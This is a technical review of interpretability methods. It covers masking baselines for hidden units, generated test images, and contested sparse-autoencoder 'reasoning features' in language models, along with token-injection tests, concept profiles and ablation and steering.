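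Repeating the test with several fillers is a further safeguard. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that covers regions of a picture in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. They ran it with eight filler colours and compared the top-scoring regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed hardly more than randomly chosen ones would. If a unit passes the test with black but fails with grey or with patches from other pictures, it probably reacted to the filler.

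Some researchers remove the distortion by retraining the network. In ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"), Sara Hooker and colleagues train new copies of a network on inputs with parts blacked out, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues tested LIME's explanations by covering the regions it ranked highest and counting how often the prediction changed. On the original ResNet-50, LIME's rankings did about as well as random ones, but on a retrained network they did better than random. Retraining has a serious drawback for testing a hidden unit, because the new copy has different weights. Unit 53 in the copy may not do what unit 53 did in the original, so testing the copy gives little evidence about the original unit.

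Sridhar and colleagues correct only the network's final scores. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of class scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal was often as good as retraining or better, while changing the filler gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values sometimes increased the bias, as it did for XGBoost, a decision-tree program, on two of the three tabular datasets.

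They conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output. This suggests that information about the correct class survives inside the network, but individual units could still change a great deal when a filler appears. MCal does not alter the units' activations, so it cannot correct a masking test of a unit. The researcher could apply the same idea to hidden units by estimating how the filler shifts each unit's activation on inputs without the concept, which is what the baseline does.

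### Units that respond to absence

Masking tests usually look for a unit whose activation falls when the concept disappears. Some units do the opposite. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if its activation is lower with the concept than without it:

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0]),

where x is the rest of the input and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A network can build such a unit from two parts: a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that keeps the unit active otherwise. The positive part can come from a second concept or from a constant.

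Hesse and colleagues point out that the definition describes an ideal edit. Removing a concept from a photograph means filling its region with something else, which may introduce new concepts. They think this does not affect their results, but it matters for a masking test. If a unit encodes the absence of fences and the filler shows a fence, the unit's activation will fall even though it never responded to the removed object.

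One of their experiments shows how such units arise. They trained a small network to decide whether a picture contains a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. The output for "no green pixel" received positive input from the other colours and negative input from green. A simplified version of such a unit is max(0, 0.1n − 2g), where n is the number of other coloured pixels and g the number of green ones. The table shows the results a masking test would give if the filler itself had no effect.

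| Picture | Original | One green pixel covered | One other pixel covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 others, no green | 1.0 | not possible | 0.9 |
| 10 others, 1 green | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 others, 2 green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row could mislead a researcher in a different way. In the first picture, the unit looks like a weak detector of the other colours, and covering pixels cannot reveal the role of green because the picture contains no green. In the second, covering the green pixel changes the unit's output far more than covering another pixel does. A score that ignores the direction of the change, such as the silhouette score, would count this as a response to green, although the unit is active only when green is missing. In the third, the unit's output does not change, because the sum inside the brackets rises from −3 to −1 and both values become 0. Measuring the sum would reveal the effect.

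Inserting the concept solves the problem of the first picture. Hesse and colleagues did this with three networks trained on ImageNet, in effect reversing the masking check. For every unit in the last layer before the classifier, they searched the pictures for the patches that activated it least. They then pasted these patches into the corners of the 100 pictures that activated it most, using random patches as the baseline. The table gives average activations for patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

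| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones did, so the join at the patch's edge cannot explain the effect. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In some ResNet-50 channels, the suppressing patches showed similar classes. One channel that mattered for recognising Border Collies was less active when features of another breed, the Leonberger, were present.

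These counts probably overstate how many units encode the absence of something a person would name. Under the definition, a concept can be any family of patterns that lowers the activation, even if the patterns share no meaning. A search through thousands of patches will find such a pattern for almost any unit with negative weights. For the illustrated channels, Hesse and colleagues picked three of eight patches by hand to make the meaning clearer, and the full sets for two channels showed several concepts. The averages also include the positions under the patch. VGG19 sets negative values to 0 in the next step, so later layers may receive a smaller drop than the table suggests.

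The same experiment tested an older kind of description, a logical formula such as "water and not blue", chosen so that its labels overlap best with the unit's activations. Hesse and colleagues inserted patches that showed the negated concept, which is "blue" in this example. In VGG19 the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same channels, and in ResNet-50 both averages were 0.15. The "not" described where the unit was inactive in the dataset, but the negated concept did not suppress the unit.

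The absence of a feature also matters when researchers try to stop a network from using a misleading clue. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch and no malignant case did. They applied a standard remedy, penalising the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they put patches on the malignant cases instead, the network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the network for this as well raised the figure to 43%.

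### Test images from generative models

Generative models can make edits that look more natural than a coloured patch, such as changing a suit from black to red. They can also produce new pictures of a concept from its name. Only editing reproduces the paired comparison of the swap test, and automated systems differ in how much they rely on editing.

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, investigates units in image networks. It uses a vision-language model to write small programs that find images a unit responds to, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation. MAIA can therefore compare the unit's activation on an original image and an edited version, but it chooses its own experiments and may not make this comparison for every hypothesis, so the strength of the evidence can vary from unit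 to unit.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a fixed final test in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, looks for features that influence a network's score for an object, such as a background that makes the network more likely to recognise a vase. SAIA first experiments freely with generated and edited images. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second language model writes two sets of image descriptions, and an image generator turns them into pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the suspected feature. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again, up to ten times. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

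To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition systems that deliberately depend on chosen features, with 18 types of dependence among them. Each system gives a lower score when its chosen feature is missing. They report that SAIA performed better with rounds of self-evaluation. On existing networks, SAIA found that CLIP's image encoder recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These results concern a network's scores, not its hidden units, but a unit's activation could be used in place of the score.

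SAIA's final test has a baseline, but it compares two sets of pictures and not matched pairs. Everything except the suspected feature varies from picture to picture, so a correlated feature can be more common in one set. If it appears in a share p₁ of the pictures with the suspected feature and p₀ of those without, the expected difference between the sets is

α + β(p₁ − p₀),

where α is the response to the suspected feature and β the response to the correlated one. Suppose that children appear in 80% of the generated classrooms and in 30% of the other scenes. A unit that responds only to children would then show a difference of 0.5 and look like a classroom detector. Editing each picture to replace the classroom and keep the child would give a difference of 0. One of SAIA's own runs resembles this case. It first concluded that a network recognised teddy bears by their educational settings,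 then noticed that the highest scores went to pictures in which a child was playing with the bear. The agent caught the mistake by looking at the pictures, and might have missed a less visible feature.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, propose a method, SIEVE, whose test has no baseline pictures at all. It works in three stages:

1. Select units that respond much more strongly to some pictures than to most, and take the 20 pictures that activate each one most.
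2. Crop these pictures to the regions that activate the unit, sort them into groups of similar images, and use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts for each group from a list.
3. Generate new pictures from the name of each concept and measure the activation rate, the share of them that activate the unit strongly.

For one unit in the image network ResNet-18, the activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards", so the test rejected the second description, which had seemed plausible from the original pictures. For the layer of ResNet-50 just before the output, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that chose from the same list of 3,000 words.

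Part of this lead may come from selection, because SIEVE discards concepts that fail the same test. In the final layer, where each unit stands for a known class, the two methods' descriptions were almost equally similar to the true answer (0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect). With a shorter list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead.

The test by Ji and colleagues, which they call an intervention, shows only that pictures of the concept activate the unit. Almost every picture of a curly dense coat also contains a dog, so a unit that responds to dogs would have a high activation rate too. The activation rate is a form of precision, a metric that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues because it can give a perfect score to a concept that is too narrow. New pictures protect against chance matches and peculiarities of the original dataset, but the image generator learned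 from photographs in which coats and dogs also occur together.

A researcher could turn this into a paired test by fixing the random noise from which the image generator starts and changing only one phrase in the prompt. "A dog with a curly coat" would become "a dog with a smooth coat" for the treatment and "a dog with a wavy, curly coat" for the baseline, so the dog would appear in all three pictures. Fixed noise does not guarantee that the pose and background stay the same, so the researcher would still have to compare the pictures and discard those in which something else has changed.

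## What has the check shown about features in language models?

Researchers have recently used edited inputs to test whether language models contain "reasoning features". Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Several groups have searched them for sparse autoencoder features that represent the reasoning itself, usually finding candidates by comparing activations on different kinds of text. But reasoning text has its own vocabulary, so a feature that detects the word "wait" could look like one that detects a model rechecking its work.

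### The case for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, first posted in March 2025, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue that they have found features "causally linked to reasoning behavior" in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models often use words that people use when thinking aloud, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". The researchers hypothesise that these words mark moments of uncertainty, reflection and exploration inside the model.

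They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more frequent in the chains of thought. They then gave each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features a score:

ReasonScore = p × H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all features' average activation near the ten words (from two tokens before to three tokens after), and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature with p = 0.5% and q = 0.1% scores 0.004 if it is equally active near all ten words, but −0.001 if it is active near only one. The score therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but not features that detect the whole class of words. Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept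 46 that seemed to follow uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

They also looked for these 46 features in autoencoders trained on other combinations of model and text, counting a feature as present if the other autoencoder had one with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama-3.1-8B) | ordinary | 0% |
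| Reasoning model | ordinary | 0% |
| Base model | chains of thought | 4% |
| Reasoning model | chains of thought | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

This is evidence that the features do not merely detect words. In the third row, the base model processed the same words, so an autoencoder trained on it should have learned features for them too. However, Galichin and colleagues note that their method can miss a feature whose direction changed when the model learned to reason. Computing the same figures for features unrelated to reasoning would show how often that happens.

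Other researchers use the term similarly. For example, *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes long chains of thought as containing more reasoning features than short ones, along with many noisy features.

### Inserting a feature's favourite words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning text than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

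They test the second requirement by token injection, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, each cut to 64 tokens, and record each feature's highest activation in each text.
2. Rank the features by Cohen's d between the two kinds of text, and select the top 100.
3. Find the tokens, and the sequences of two or three tokens, on which each selected feature is most active in the reasoning texts.
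4. Insert a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. There are eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text or replacing random words with them.
5. Compute Cohen's d between the edited and unedited texts for each way, and classify the feature by the largest value.

For a feature that is most active on "wait", "but" and "let", the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday" might become "wait but let The committee met on Tuesday". The edited sentence still contains no reasoning, so a feature that detects reasoning should hardly respond to it.

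| Class | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

Ma and colleagues ran the test in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, set of reasoning texts and ranking method. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, which contains chains of thought for difficult mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers a wide range of questions. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The next table shows the share of selected features with a large response (the token-driven class) and with any response (the first three classes together).

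| Model and layer | s1K: large | s1K: any | General Inquiry: large | General Inquiry: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
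| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

Ma and colleagues say in summary that 45% to 90% of features responded. That range fits the first seven rows, which are their main experiments. In those rows, 23% to 66% of features had a large response. Across all configurations, 43% to 96% of features responded. The upper end of that range comes from two further runs on Gemma-3-4B that ranked features by measures other than Cohen's d.

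The models differ most in the large responses, which are common in the Gemma-3 models and nearly absent in the Gemma-2 models. "Any response" includes a d of 0.2, at which the activations on edited and unedited texts still overlap almost completely. The results therefore support a strong claim about words for about a quarter to two thirds of the features in the main experiments, and a weaker claim for many of the rest.

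### What the insertions leave open

Inserting words is a baseline edit in the swap test's terms, because the label stays "no reasoning". Ma and colleagues reject a feature if this edit alone changes its activation noticeably. Sellam and colleagues use a more lenient check, in which a unit passes if the treatment edit changes its activation more than the baseline edit does. Ma and colleagues have no treatment edit, which would remove the reasoning but keep the words. One such edit would be to shuffle the steps of a solution.

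The insertion tests also have no control with unrelated tokens. Any three stray tokens at the start of a text make it an unusual input, and a feature might react to that. Ma and colleagues report the most effective kind of insertion for only one configuration, in which adding tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. The scoring also favours a response, because a text's score is the feature's highest activation at any token, and each added token is another chance for a high value. To measure and subtract these effects, researchers could insert random tokens of similar frequency in the same places.

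However, insertion alone does not always have a large effect, since the same procedure produced a large response in at most 8% of features in the Gemma-2 models. The missing control is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the small responses than the large ones.

Chance should produce few false positives, even though the check takes the largest of eight effects, because each group has 500 texts. The t-statistic is d × √250, so a d of 0.2 corresponds to a t of 3.2. If insertion had no effect, a value that high would occur about once in 1,300 tests, so eight tests on each of 100 features would yield fewer than one false positive on average. Side effects of the edits are a greater concern, because a feature counts as token-driven if just one of the eight edits disturbs it strongly for any reason.

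The unpaired comparison has the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues treat the edited and unedited texts as independent groups, although each edited text was made from an unedited one, so variation between texts can hide a small but consistent response. A feature whose activation rose by 0.15 standard deviations in every text would still count as context-dependent.

Cohen's d can also exaggerate a response, because it ignores how active the feature is on reasoning text. A feature might have an average activation of 5 on reasoning text and almost 0 elsewhere. If inserted words raise it to 0.02 and the standard deviation within the groups is also 0.02, d is about 1, and the feature counts as token-driven even though its activation is only 0.4% of its average on reasoning text.

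A more informative measure is how much of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text the insertion closes. Ma and colleagues give the necessary figures for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K:

| | Ordinary text | After insertion | Reasoning text | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 416.5 | 549.8 | 558.3 | 94% |
| Median activation | 26.2 | 68.5 | 144.2 | 36% |

The paper concludes from the means that insertion raises activations to the level seen in reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate the means, and the medians suggest that insertion raises a typical feature's activation only about a third of the way to that level.

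### Can a feature respond to both words and reasoning?

A feature that responds to certain words could also respond to reasoning. In the linear model αh + βz, h now stands for reasoning and z for the words that activate the feature most strongly. Inserting those words into ordinary text changes only z, so it measures β and leaves α unknown.

| What the feature responds to | α | β | Effect of inserting words | Effect of reasoning without the words |
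|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The feature in the middle row and the pure word detector both fail the injection test. To tell them apart, the researcher needs reasoning text without the words, which would complete the two-by-two design. Ma and colleagues produced such texts but used them only on features that had not responded to the inserted words. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out features that respond partly to words and partly to reasoning.

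The words may also be part of the reasoning. In a chain of thought, "wait" often introduces a correction, so an inserted "wait" may lead the model to process the text as if a correction were coming. This could activate a feature that represents rechecking.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to search for counterexamples. They analysed all such features in a configuration, or a random 20 if there were more. The procedure has five steps:

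1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts, with the feature's activation at each token, and proposes a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of texts that strongly activate the feature, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording.
3. The researchers run the model under study on all ten. If M is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, a text without reasoning counts as a counterexample above 0.5M, and a paraphrase counts below 0.05M.
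4. They repeat this until they have three counterexamples of each kind, or for at most ten rounds.
5. Gemini classifies the feature on the basis of all the evidence.

One feature of Gemma-3-4B was active on a text that worked out how many marbles a girl had. It was just as active on a text that began "First, I need to unlock the front door", but inactive when the marble text was reworded to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". Gemini concluded that the feature detects the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Another feature seemed to respond to the division of a problem into steps, but it also responded to china-packing instructions containing the words "separately" and "individually".

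None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the other configurations passed either.

A search this long could reject a good feature. If a feature responds wrongly to only 10% of the texts of each kind, and Gemini writes 50 of each over ten rounds, the probability of finding at least three counterexamples of both kinds is 79%. Most searches were much shorter, though. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. In two rounds, a feature with a 10% error rate would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing. Most of the features must therefore have had much higher error rates, at least on texts designed to produce wrong responses.

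The counterexamples are less clear-cut than the numbers. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes someone assembling a bookshelf and working out which board is the bottom piece by looking for pre-drilled holes. This is practical reasoning, and a feature that represents planning should respond to it. Some paraphrases, in contrast, lose the reasoning in the original. One original contains a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection, so a reasoning feature could correctly not respond to it.

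In the published procedure, Gemini writes the new texts, proposes the explanation and gives the final verdict. Having people label the texts without knowing the activations would settle which ones contain reasoning.

The paraphrases also need a baseline, such as a second paraphrase that changes just as much of the text but keeps the suspected phrase. If the feature stayed active on that version and became inactive on the paraphrase without it, the phrase would be the likely cause. If the feature became inactive on both, it might be sensitive to rewriting in general.

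A more basic gap is that Ma and colleagues did not run either stage on a feature known to be genuine, so they had no counterpart to the trained units of Sellam and colleagues. Their result of 0 out of 248 could therefore mean either that none of the candidates is a reasoning feature or that the test would reject any feature. A researcher could start with a simpler concept that depends on context, such as "inside a quotation", and check whether a feature for it passes both stages.

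The random samples could also have missed some exceptions. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 55 features did not respond to inserted words on s1K, and Ma and colleagues analysed 20 of them. If six of the 55 had been genuine, a random sample of 20 would have missed all six about 6% of the time.

### Why an autoencoder might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce a model's activations with few active features. A cue word such as "wait" produces much the same activation pattern each time, so a single feature can capture it. Reasoning can take many forms, and capturing that variation would require many features, each slightly active.

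In their model, the activation vector for a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute feature activations. If each direction has its own feature, the solution is simple. Every activation shrinks towards zero by λ/2, and those smaller than λ/2 become zero.

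Take a = 1, b = 1 and λ/2 = 0.3. The cue's feature keeps an activation of 0.7. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 1/√100 = 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem says that the features retain at most

b²·√(2/π)·e^(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b),

of the variation's average squared size. Here u is 3 and the limit is 0.3%, whereas the cue keeps 0.7² = 49%. With only four directions instead of 100, about 35% of the variation would survive. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

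The theorem assumes that the model represents reasoning in a particular way. The variation g averages zero in every direction, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts have in common. If reasoning also had a stable direction, the autoencoder would keep it as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore explains why word detectors would appear if reasoning is spread out, but whether it is spread out has to be tested by experiment. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

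### Steering gives conflicting results

Both groups also amplified features while the model wrote its answers, a technique called steering. They used the same formula and the same strength, twice the feature's maximum activation, but different models and features. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions.

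| Study and feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues, no steering | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% | 53.0% |
| Feature 16441 | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Feature 3942 | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, no steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The largest gain, for feature 61104, amounts to solving four more of the 30 AIME problems. Galichin and colleagues had first tried all 46 features on another mathematics benchmark, where nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point and eight lowered it by more than two. They chose those nine and feature 3942, which shortens the chain of thought, for the full comparison.

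The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is substantial, although Ma and colleagues describe their results as minimal changes or degradations. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so two of the features pushed the model below chance. This suggests that many of its answers were unusable, not just wrong. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports similar damage in another reasoning model, where suppressing the most active features disrupted mathematical notation and the formatting of final answers.

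A gain or loss in performance after changing a feature's activation doesn't show what the feature responds to. Amplifying a feature that detects the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and the model might then recheck its work. In a possible example, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that amplifying a feature summarised as a discourse marker for surprise, realisation or acknowledgment improved reasoning accuracy.

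### How far do the tests answer the original claim?

Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B as Galichin and colleagues, but they did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had identified. They selected their own candidates by comparing whole texts. Galichin and colleagues had selected the 46 for being active near ten specific words, so those features might well respond when such words are inserted. It is not yet known whether they would also respond to reasoning without those words, which the paraphrase test could determine.

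DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is also the only one of the six models that Galichin and colleagues' claim covers, because they say the features appear only in models trained to reason. In that model, 77% of the candidates responded to inserted words on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry. None of the 40 features that Gemini analysed passed, although on s1K it rejected 14 of 20 with high confidence, a smaller share than usual.

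The selection may have missed reasoning features. Mathematical chains of thought differ from the Pile in subject and style as well as in reasoning, so a feature for mathematical notation would rank highly. Comparing chains of thought with plain solutions to the same problems would keep the subject constant. The texts were also limited to 64 tokens. If the researchers kept the beginning of each text, the sample would consist largely of openings that restate the problem and outline a plan, and a feature for noticing an error late in a solution would have had little chance to become active.

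There is independent evidence that the candidates do not represent reasoning in general. A feature for reasoning of every kind should rank in the top 100 on both s1K and General Inquiry, but in the Gemma-3 models the two top-100 lists had only 11 to 32 features in common, depending on the model and layer.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations. They say that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single feature captures. Their results are strong evidence that researchers can't identify a reasoning feature just by showing that it activates differently on reasoning and other text, but much weaker evidence that language models have no reasoning features.

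### Keeping the word and changing its role

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, separates a word from its function more directly. The study covers 188 elements of the programming language Python and all 147,456 neurons in the hidden layers of OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code. For the word "for", prompt set A contains loops that begin with it, and set B contains it inside a comment, quoted text or a name, where it does not start a loop. A neuron that detected only the word would be equally active on both sets.

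A program generates the prompts and controls or records the other factors:

| Factor | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Role of the word | Present in set A, absent in set B |
| The word itself | Same in both sets |
| Names, values, nesting, length and surrounding code | Drawn at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files |
| Other program elements nearby | Drawn at those rates and meant to match between the sets |
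| The neuron's ordinary activity | Measured on a third set (C) of ordinary code |

Wilam records each neuron's activation x at the word and converts it to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at similar positions, such as keywords in the first fifth of a prompt. The neuron's response to the role is its average z in set A minus its average z in set B. A response of 2 means the role raises the activation by 2σ₀. The responses of all neurons form the "profile" of the program element.

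To measure how much a profile depends on the particular prompts, Wilam generated sets A and B twice, with new names and surroundings but the same eight basic forms of the element. The distance between the two profiles is √(2(1 − c)), where c is their cosine similarity. The median similarity was 0.986, a distance of 0.17. Wilam uses each element's own distance as the unit for judging other changes.

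| Change | Shift in the profile, in units |
|---|---|
| New names and surroundings | 1, by definition |
| Different proportions of the recorded factors | 2.34 (median) |
| Matching the nearby elements in A and B, for "for" | 2.95 |
| The same, for "with" | 5.50 |

Changing the mixture of prompts thus moved a typical profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts from the same mixture. Only four of the 188 elements had profiles that moved by less than one unit. The unit is small because both versions use the same eight basic forms, and Wilam warns that the unit understates the total uncertainty. Even so, results about which neurons respond to loops depend partly on the kind of code in the prompts.

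The last two rows come from a failure in the design. The sets were meant to differ by at most 15 percentage points in how often any other program element appeared nearby. But for eight compound statements, such as loops and conditions, the largest difference was between 19 and 68 points, so their profiles partly reflect the neighbouring code.

The profiles are still much stronger than chance would produce. Wilam shuffled the labels A and B for 31 elements and compared each real profile with the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The real profile was always at least 7.2 times as large. But shuffling cannot detect the mismatch in neighbouring code, because it removes that difference along with the difference in role.

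The choice of prompts also affects studies of circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task. Wilam cites a 2026 study by Wu, Tonin and Cevher that measured how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts or rephrase them with other templates. They found that circuits still depended on the template even when kept small.

The neurons that responded to "for" varied with both its role and the token that represents it. Wilam took the 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest values in each profile and measured how much these groups overlapped. Two random groups would share 5% of their neurons, while the two versions of the same loop profile shared 87%.

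| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a one-line way to build a list) | about 25% |
| Indented loop and unindented loop, which the model reads as two different tokens | 49% |

A pure word detector would appear in none of these groups, because subtracting set B cancels its response. A neuron that responds to "for" in any grammatical role would appear in both groups of the first comparison, and a pure loop detector would appear in both groups of the second. The groups overlap only partially, which suggests that many neurons respond to a particular combination of role and token.

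Set B introduces another correlated feature because its words mostly appear inside comments, strings and names. A neuron that responds to any working code outside these places would therefore have a high value for "for", "while" and many other elements. This may be one reason the neurons in the "for" group also tend to belong to the groups of many other elements. For 18 elements, set B also includes the word in another grammatical role, as when "for" appears in a comprehension, but these prompts make up only 1.8% of all B prompts. Using only these prompts as the baseline would put the word in working code in both sets.

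## Does a unit that passes also affect the network's output?

A unit that passes the check may still have no effect on the output, which is why Luigi has a separate verification mode for each. Researchers distinguish here between a concept that a network encodes and one that it uses. A small extension of the linear model makes the difference exact. Suppose again that a unit's activation is αh + βz, where h is the concept and z a correlated feature, and that

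output = γ × activation + r,

where γ is the weight that later layers give the unit, and r is everything that reaches the output by other routes. The input check measures α. To measure γ, the researcher has to change the activation directly and observe the output. Adding the concept to the input changes the output by αγ through this unit, which is zero if either α or γ is zero.

The table shows the four possible cases for the hypothesis "conjunction".

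| Does the concept change the unit? | Does the unit change the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit fires on conjunctions and makes a pronoun more likely as the next word |
| Yes | No | The unit fires on conjunctions, but all its outgoing weights are zero |
| No | Yes | The unit fires on any word after a comma and makes a pronoun more likely as the next word |
| No | No | The unit has activation 0 on every input |

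Mixed cases seem to be common. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 6,800 sparse autoencoder features from two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its output weights promote most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is roughly how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list rises when they amplify the feature. Few features scored high on both. High input scores occurred mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

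Neither score corresponds exactly to α or γ. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model generated "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word were "primary". So the feature affected the output, but not by promoting its own word.

### Removing or amplifying a unit

Ablation removes a unit's contribution while the network processes an input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. If a unit's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, a 0 is outside the range that later layers normally receive, and the output may change for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with an average of 5.5 keeps it within that range but still removes the unit's information about the current input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse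 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses mean ablation in its main experiments. To ablate a sparse autoencoder feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from the model's internal vector.

Ablation needs a control too, because removing any part of a network can disturb it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes a design with three runs per sentence: one with all features intact, one without the features suspected of detecting grammatical errors, and one without an equal number of random features. The third run serves the same purpose as the baseline swap. Removing the suspected features has to affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, and by a larger margin than removing the random features does.

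Researchers can also steer a model by amplifying a feature. Arad and colleagues add s × a_max to the feature's activation, where a_max is the largest feature activation on the prompt and s is the steering strength. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls features "sufficient" if activating them improves a model's reasoning in one language, "necessary" if suppressing them harms its reasoning in another, and "specific" if matched random features do not have the same effect.

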